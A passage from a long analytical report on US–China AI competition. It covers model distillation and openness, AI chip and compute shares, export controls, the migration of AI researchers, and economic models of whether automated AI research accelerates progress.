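American developers also learn from Chinese ones, and more easily, because Chinese companies publish so much. DeepSeek described a way to make models use less memory and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute, and any company can adopt them. Epoch AI notes that some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so a Chinese idea may help most at an American company with larger runs.

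Open weights also give American developers a legal way to learn from another company's model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western model, Inkling, whose developer could legally learn from Moonshot's Kimi. Some of Kimi's capabilities may have come from American models, so American companies could be getting them back through a company in Beijing.

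The rest of the world mostly uses these models without building on them. Within a year of their first release, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Gul. Their share of all use is lower, because most of Claude's customers, for example, don't go through OpenRouter.

Companies at the frontier gain less from this exchange than followers do. A follower can use the leader's methods and learn from its model's answers. The leader can also use a follower's methods, but it has little to learn from a weaker model's answers.

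### When AI does the research

Automated AI research gives leading AI developers a reason to share less. A model that speeds up its owner's research may be worth more to the company as an internal tool than as a product, and selling access to it helps rivals catch up. Holding a model back stops distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a company that holds back its best model loses revenue, and Lambert expects no leading developer to stop selling access altogether.

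Followers may become less open as well. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety, apparently a first for a Chinese company. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is also moving towards closed releases. If other Chinese companies do the same, their Chinese and American rivals will learn less from them.

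On the other hand, a follower's own AI could get better at working out how the leader did something. Agents could read every paper and product announcement, study how a released model behaves, and try hundreds of possible methods on small models until one gives similar results. This work took months after AlphaFold 2 and o1, and agents might cut it to weeks. The follower would still need chips for the trials and about three months for the full training run. It would also have very little to study if the leader kept its model secret.

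## Who has the chips and data centres

China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the United States has more than two-thirds. Chinese models trail American ones by months, but Chinese AI chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, and China can make far fewer of them. Latecomers have closed similar gaps before, most clearly in memory chips.

### How Japan and South Korea caught up in memory chips

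Intel's first successful memory chip, from 1970, stored about a thousand bits (1K), and each later generation stored four times as much as the one before. Japanese companies began a year or two behind the American ones and were ahead by the early 1980s. South Korea's Samsung then overtook the Japanese. The lags below are approximate because some histories date a chip from a working prototype and others from mass production.

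| Generation | Japan's lag behind the US | Samsung's lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 1K and 4K (1970–74) | one to two years | – |
| 16K (1976) | about a year | – |
| 64K (1979) | none | about four years |
| 256K (1982) | Japan ahead | about two years |
| 1M (1985) | Japan ahead | about a year |
| 4M (1987) | Japan ahead | about six months |
| 16M (1989) | Japan ahead | a few months |
| 64M (1992) | – | none (Samsung first) |

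In the late 1970s, Japan's government and five companies shared the cost of a research programme on dense chips. The programme also helped Nikon and Canon develop lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Samsung made its first 64K chip in 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. Samsung kept building factories through the price collapse of 1985, which drove Intel out of the memory business. A trade agreement between the United States and Japan then propped up prices, which helped Samsung.

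In *Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging* (2001), the economists Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim examined why South Korean companies caught up in some industries and not in others. They argued that a follower has a better chance if it can predict where the technology is heading, because it can then aim for the next generation instead of the current one. The follower also needs access to outside knowledge, through licences, hiring or purchases. Memory chips changed quickly, but everyone knew that the next generation would store four times as much. Samsung could therefore skip the early generations and start with 64K chips.

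AI chip development is also fairly predictable, since chipmakers publish their plans years ahead. But Samsung could buy the same machines as its rivals, whereas export controls keep China from buying the best lithography machines.

### Who has AI compute now

The usual unit of AI compute is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finks* put the world total above 15 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has about 5 million, or a quarter of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The total has probably more than doubled since then, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

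Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent, depending on what they count:

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips have ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Performance of known AI clusters, by location (May 2025) | about 75% | 15% |
| Computing power, by owner (end of 2025) | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Electrical capacity, by owner | – | about 11% |

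The first row comes from customs records and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and includes chips that China makes itself. The 15 percent figure is older and covers only the clusters Epoch AI could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, warns that figures for Chinese systems are lower bounds because China discloses so little.

China's share is 5 percent measured by computing power but 11 percent in gigawatts. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains that the gigawatt share is higher because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. It projects that this share will reach about 15 percent by 2031.

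The 5 percent figure also leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would raise China's share to 8 or 9 percent. A tenth is therefore a reasonable estimate of the share of compute located in China, although Chinese companies can use more by renting chips abroad.

The five American companies in the table are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They don't use all their chips to develop AI models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they rent some to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and use others to choose which advertisements and posts to show users.

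The American lead also depends on other countries. Nvidia, Google and AMD design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. TSMC gets its most advanced lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and much of the memory used with the chips comes from South Korea. A war over Taiwan would leave American companies with the chips they already had but very few new ones. China would suffer too, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

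### Why Chinese AI chips lag

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Chinese company SMIC makes most of their processors. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength can print very fine patterns. SMIC can't buy these machines, so it uses an older kind and prints the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and riskier. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million in the same area. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

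A chipmaker can compensate for low density with larger pieces of silicon, but larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the yield, meaning the share of pieces that work, is roughly

*Y* = *e*^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the piece. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² piece would have a yield of only 12 percent. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two pieces of about 665 mm², many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which relies more on SMIC, Huawei went down to two pieces of about 400 mm². In Epoch AI's example, that change would double the yield from 18 to 35 percent, but each chip would have 40 percent less silicon for computing.

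The tightest constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data. If the data arrives too slowly, the processor sits idle. Before American controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce HBM.

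Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Half of them, the Ascend 950PR model, use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 430,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM from 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Huawei's 1.5 million chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's AI chip output.

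With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could be about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. The 4 percent figure is higher because it also includes chips with foreign HBM and chips with no HBM. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei makes about half a percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so its share would double. Huawei might also keep making chips with slower memory, which would bring its total above 1 percent.

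Epoch AI splits Nvidia's advantage over this HBM-only output into two factors:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

China closes much of its memory gap over those two years, but its chips fall further behind in speed. Nvidia's current B300 does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and by next year the ratio should be about 17.5. The time lag barely changes, though. Nvidia's B200 dates from late 2024, and Huawei's first chip to come close to it is due in late 2028, which keeps Huawei about four years behind.

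Huawei looks better on other measures. It connects far more chips into one fast system, up to 8,192 in a product due this quarter, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

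Forecasts to 2028 could be wrong, since they rely on company plans and analysts' guesses about memory production. But the gap between Huawei and Nvidia is so large that errors would hardly affect the conclusion. Even in a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI finds that Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

### Electricity, smuggled chips and rented chips

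China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it has enough power to run inefficient chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which has 384 Ascend chips, draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware, but power is cheaper in China and data centres there face fewer restrictions on using it.

This advantage is worth little without chips to plug in. CNAS reported in May 2026 that chip production had become a binding limit on how fast anyone could add AI compute. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has as much compute as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Its compute is 7 percent of that at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The buildings took about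 two years each, which is not especially fast.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first counts chips that indictments and press investigations show leaving legal supply chains, then adjusts for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. This adjustment depends heavily on a guess that the authorities and reporters have detected about a quarter of the trade. The second uses the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market and their typical volumes, which gives about 700,000.

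Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese companies could legally rent chips in Malaysia that no one was allowed to ship to them in China, so they didn't need to smuggle chips to use them. The US Commerce Department had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). None of the figures above for China's share include rented chips.

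### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under a US rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the aim is to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent and companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

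Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 220 of the newer B300s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between linked sites.

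Data centres that already rent this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that want to buy more American chips. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks chips sent there may end up in China. Some American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

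EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate against the rule. The Business Times reports that data-centre operators in Asia were soon looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones.

The rule could slow Moonshot. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so a successor that might have arrived in January 2027 could slip to July or later. In those six months, American models would gain about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at their usual pace, or about 16 at their pace between June and November. Moonshot could match part of that gain with smaller updates like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

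Moonshot's estimate applies only to a complete cut-off, which has not happened. The US government may grant licences, and Chinese companies can still rent a few hundred chips at a time from unconnected data centres. That would be too few for a large training run but enough for small experiments or for running copies of a finished model.

### Whether controls help China in the long run

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Huang has called this shift a "horrible outcome" for America. Huawei would gain customers, revenue and, above all, software experience. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI companies constantly find faults in it for Nvidia to fix. If Chinese developers did the same for Huawei,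 its chips would improve faster than their specifications suggest, and China would eventually have a chip industry that American controls couldn't restrict.

By early 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. It reportedly expects AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, 2026). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

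Huawei also plans to get around the controls by stacking layers of processor circuits, which would pack in more transistors without better lithography. Much of the equipment for this isn't under American controls, and China has long experience in assembling chips. Huawei will begin with phone processors this year and plans to use the technique in AI chips from 2030.

But extra demand can't raise Huawei's output much while memory is the bottleneck. TechNode says even the timing of DeepSeek's order depends on how many chips Huawei can make. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models, not to train them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software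 for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

China also wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed, and it hasn't always taken Nvidia's chips when it could. In April 2025 the United States banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and in July it allowed them again. China then restricted imports itself. In January 2026 the United States began to consider sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, as Baker McKenzie explains, but shipments had stalled by the spring. Selling China more chips would therefore not necessarily stop it from replacing them with its own.

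Chris McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the United States should keep its controls because Huawei is weak. His argument is stronger than Huang's for this decade, because controls have clearly reduced how much compute China has, while Huawei has so far gained mostly in sales. Huang's argument is better for the 2030s, when Huawei may have mature software, plenty of Chinese-made memory and stacked chips. How much that matters depends on whether the lead in AI is still contested by then.

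### Compute when AI does the research

Automated research needs chips to run the AI agents as well as their experiments. Suppose a leader has a million H100-equivalents and uses half for agents and half for experiments. A follower with 100,000 and the same split could run a tenth as many agents and a tenth as many experiments, and it could add agents only by cutting experiments. Until now, a follower could partly make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people, but this helps less if agents do most of the work.

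The United States could also move chips into AI research quickly. American companies now use many of their chips to answer customers' questions or choose advertisements, and could give them to AI researchers instead if that paid better. China has far fewer chips it could move this way. Its AI companies also have less money for chips, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

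China's disadvantage would probably be smaller in running agents than in testing their ideas. An agent writes its answers one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read much of the model from memory. The agent's speed therefore depends largely on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind. Counting only Huawei chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 32 times as much bandwidth as Huawei in 2028, compared with about 100 times as much computing power. Chinese companies could run agents on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Many of those agents would then be waiting for experiments, which would be a serious handicap if experiments turn out to limit the pace of research.

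### Whether AI could speed up Chinese chipmaking

AI could help China most with software for its own chips. Engineers can test code in minutes, and Kimi K3 already matched Claude Fable 5 at writing fast, low-level code for AI chips. Agents could rewrite Chinese developers' programs for Ascend chips and find faults in Huawei's software much faster than its engineers do now. That would let China get more computing out of the chips it has, and might finally make them reliable for training.

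Manufacturing is harder to speed up. AI could search factory measurements for the causes of defects, and each small gain in yield would mean more working chips from the same wafers. But Epoch AI assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to having a finished AI chip. A factory can test many changes at once and check some early, but engineers still have to wait to see how the final product performs.

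AI would probably help least with EUV machines. ASML and its suppliers spent about two decades learning to make the light source and the nearly perfect mirrors, and much of what they know isn't in any document an AI could read. An AI system could propose and simulate designs, but Chinese companies would still have to make the parts, find out why they fail and try again. This can be slow, as it was with China's WS-15 jet engine.

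Lee and Lim's two conditions suggest that AI would help a follower most where the goal is clear and the missing knowledge can be worked out from data, as in software and some of the work on yields. AI wouldn't replace the machines that China can't buy, and TSMC, ASML and Nvidia can use AI too, with better models and decades of their own production data. China might therefore match today's best chips some years sooner than it would without AI, but still be behind the best chips of that time.

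## Where AI researchers train and work

China has far fewer chips than the United States, but more of the researchers who publish at one of the most selective AI conferences now work in China than in the United States. China also trains most of its own experts, as the careers of DeepSeek's staff illustrate.

### DeepSeek's staff

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to list every institution where the people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers had worked or studied. Those papers include the one on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

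Institutional histories were available for 201 of the 223 people. Of those, 111 (55 percent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24 percent) had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year. By 2025, 171 of the 201 were in China and 15 were in the United States.

In June 2026 the two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It covers seven papers, up to DeepSeek V4, and 356 authors. The share who had spent their whole careers in China was almost unchanged at 53.5 percent (145 of 271). Of those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had never left Chinese institutions, so experience abroad seems more common in DeepSeek's core team than among its other authors.

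The true share of home-grown staff is probably higher, because records in OpenAlex seem to mix up people with the same name. The 2025 study lists a children's hospital in Boston and the drug company Otsuka as current employers of some DeepSeek authors, which is unlikely for people who had just built a language model. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied and built companies in China. About a quarter of the authors on the V3 paper were not researchers; they worked in data annotation, business or compliance.

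Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's staff were experienced, contrary to the popular view. The median member of its core team had 501 citations, compared with 338 for the authors OpenAI listed for o1. But the OpenAI figure covers its whole list, and the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249.

They also conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. Data on the staff of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, can't show how common this is, because they leave out almost everyone who trained in America and stayed.

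*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses a better sample for this question. It follows 100 researchers with first degrees from China who were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to China and three were elsewhere. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot, the company that makes the Kimi models.

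### Where top researchers study and work

The 100 researchers came from a longer project that classifies authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The project began with the 2019 conference, continued with MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and extends to 2025 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026). The 2022 figures are ranges where published versions differ.

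| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | – | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Working in China, among those with a Chinese first degree | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The United States has not lost researchers in absolute terms. NeurIPS accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so the number of its authors working in the United States probably more than doubled. The number in China grew about fifteenfold.

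About 31 percent of authors with Chinese first degrees still work outside China. Since 57 percent of all authors have Chinese first degrees, those working abroad make up about 18 percent of the total, a larger share than all authors with American first degrees. The United States therefore depends heavily on people from China, its main rival.

Counts from the conference probably overstate China's position at the frontier. The Economist's own count puts the Chinese share of first degrees at 51 percent, but the magazine notes that Chinese scientists often need conference papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work in companies that publish little. Peking University has replaced Google at the top of the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions, perhaps partly because Google publishes less. People from China are also prominent inside American companies. The Economist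 reports that a leaked staff list for Meta's "superintelligence lab" described half the staff as from China.

### Migration and travel limits

The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the number of sampled authors working in each country minus the number who took their first degrees there (for the United States, 34 minus 13 percent, or 21 percent, of a little over 10,000 people), so they count moves made over whole careers rather than in a single year.

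Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the last year alone. Arrivals still exceed departures, but the net inflow fell from about 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025 (these appear to be monthly averages). The data don't cover AI talent in China, so they can't show how the two countries compare. The latest drop may also be overstated if new jobs take time to appear in the records.

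International enrolment in science and engineering at American universities fell 9 percent between 2024 and 2025, mainly because 24 percent fewer master's students came from India, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. The Trump administration has also made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers.

China has not attracted many of the people the United States is turning away. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that few have come. For every American researcher working in China, 30 researchers from China work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China's gains have come almost entirely from keeping its own graduates.

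China now also uses the law to keep its AI researchers. In May 2026, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, described a requirement that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek get official approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some only had to report their plans. On 15 September, new rules allowed the government to stop people from leaving if it thinks they endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, the approval requirement reportedly expanded to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, as 정 wrote in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026).

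England tried to keep its know-how at home during the industrial revolution, when it was the leader. China is doing the same as a follower, with more to learn from foreign colleagues. The limits could also backfire if ambitious engineers go abroad early in their careers, before they are important enough to need permission.

### Collaboration around two poles

Researchers can also share know-how across borders by writing papers together. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) studies about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021.

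Simple counts of joint papers are misleading because productive countries work more with everyone. In 2021 France wrote 198 papers with Italy and only 52 with Tunisia, but the French papers were 5 percent of Italy's international total and 15 percent of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore generated random networks in which each country kept, on average, its total number of joint papers and its number of partner countries. They then calculated

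*z* = (observed papers − expected papers) / standard deviation

for every pair of countries. A score above 2 means that two countries work together clearly more than their size would predict. They did the same with citations.

The United States and China write more joint papers than they used to, but since the 2000s the number has fallen further and further behind what the growth of their research would predict. Their citations of each other show the same pattern. The two countries have become separate poles, and other productive countries have moved in different directions:

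| Direction of movement | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |

A country can move towards China and still be closer to the United States. In the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17, mostly neighbours and old partners. Some classifications are also uncertain. Australia and Spain move towards both powers in one part of the analysis and only towards China in another.

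The data on joint papers end in 2021, before ChatGPT and China's new travel limits, so the split may be wider now. It probably has little effect on frontier models, because companies made more than 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. The split matters more for universities and for the tacit knowledge that students and visiting researchers used to carry between the two countries.

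### If AI replaces researchers

These patterns matter less if AI does the research. If an AI agent can do everything a human researcher can, a country's research workforce is its people plus as many agents as its chips can run.

As a rough illustration, the NeurIPS shares can stand for the size of each country's research workforce, with 34 for the United States and 41 for China. China then starts with a fifth more research labour. The United States has about seven times as much compute, so if agents add 10 to the Chinese workforce, they would add 70 to the American one. China would then have about half as much research labour as the United States (51 against 104). With ten times as many agents in both countries, it would have less than a fifth as much (141 against 734). As the number of agents grows, the ratio approaches one to seven, the same as the ratio of compute.

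If AI agents replaced researchers, only a country with plenty of compute could easily overcome a shortage of researchers. The United States is best placed to benefit because it trains few of its own researchers and has most of the chips. China would lose the advantage it has just gained from its large number of graduates. Zegart and Johnston argue that export controls and spending on compute can't by themselves counter China's strength in talent, but in this scenario chips could offset most of it.

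### If AI multiplies the best researchers

Agents may instead be good at carrying out research but poor at choosing what to try. Suppose one in five of an excellent researcher's ideas works, compared with one in twenty of an average researcher's. If each can test ten ideas a year, the excellent researcher can expect two successes and the average researcher half a success. If agents let each test 1,000, those numbers rise to 200 and 50.

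A company with enough chips for 2,000 tests would do even better by giving all the tests to the excellent researcher, who would get 400 successes instead of the pair's 250. This works only up to a point, because one person can follow only so many projects and eventually runs out of good ideas. Up to that point, as agents improve, who directs the research matters more and the number of researchers matters less. Ordinary engineers would still help a country use AI throughout its economy.

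Under these conditions a country needs a few hundred outstanding people, and it helps if they work in the same places. In 2022 far more of the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked in the United States than in any other country, according to MacroPolo. China's position has probably improved since then. Moonshot and DeepSeek have shown that China has enough excellent people to run several competitive companies.

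### Which is happening in 2026

AI is already replacing some research labour. SenseTime, for example, had Claude launch and monitor its training runs. American models improved unusually fast in 2026 even though far fewer researchers moved to the United States in 2025, but this is weak evidence that AI made up for the missing researchers. Most of the people who came earlier are still there, and a student who stays away today would not have led a research team for years. The loss could still hurt the United States later, unless AI has replaced those researchers by then.

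More evidence supports multiplication. In 2026 tests, described in the next section, agents did much better at engineering than at inventing new methods. The number of DeepSeek authors also grew from 223 to 356 while the group that worked on every paper stayed at 31, although a company can keep a stable core for many reasons. The Chinese government appears to believe that individuals matter, since it chooses whose travel to restrict by their importance to the country and not just by rank or employer, but officials' beliefs are not evidence of how research works.

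For now, AI seems to replace much of the routine work and increase the output of the people who direct it. This reduces the value of China's large supply of graduates, but makes it more damaging for the United States to lose even a few of its best researchers, many of whom come from China. A researcher who returned to China, as Yang Zhilin did, could bring the judgement needed to direct thousands of agents, but would have far fewer chips there to run them on.

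## Whether automated AI research speeds up the leader first

Automated AI research has already begun to speed up the leading American companies. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis reported by AP (2026) on 5 November. How this affects the gap between countries depends on when followers speed up too, and by how much.

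Some people expect the first country to automate AI research to stay ahead for good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this the dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that once AI does most of the research, any gap will grow ever faster.

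### How better AI speeds up research

AI research needs labour to think of ideas and write code, and compute to run experiments. Automation multiplies the labour. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a single company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

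The feedback loop between better AI and faster research could still fade, because good ideas get harder to find. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) gives the condition for the loop to keep going. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort produces more than enough extra researchers for the next one, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows.

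The same condition follows from a formula in Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* *F*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *F* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* describes how much harder improvements get as algorithms improve, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. When AI supplies all the effort, *F* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*φ*+*λ*−1). This growth rate keeps rising if *φ* + *λ* is above 1, or equivalently if *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is above 1.

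Eth and Davidson judged from past efficiency gains that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. More recent estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research. If researchers don't duplicate work, each doubling of efficiency would take 11 percent less time than the last at *r* = 1.2, and 28 percent less at *r* = 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half if *r* stayed in this range and nothing else slowed it. Ho and Whitfill warn in a post for Epoch AI that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and they call for experiments.

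A better model can help research by needing less compute to run or by being able to do more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates these two effects. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies on the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. A follower with inefficient models could compensate by using more chips, if it had them, but running extra copies doesn't help with a task the model can't do.

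### Whether compute is the bottleneck

A million AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for experiments. How much they would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how well labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu define research effort as

*F* = (*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *K* is research compute, *L* is labour and *γ* is the weight on compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, more labour has these effects:

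| Labour | Research effort if *σ* = 0.5 | Research effort if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |

When *σ* is below 1, effort has a ceiling (2 in this example). Acceleration could then continue only if improvements got easier to find as algorithms improved, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

The estimate of *σ* uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a *σ* of 2.58, which means labour and compute can easily replace each other.

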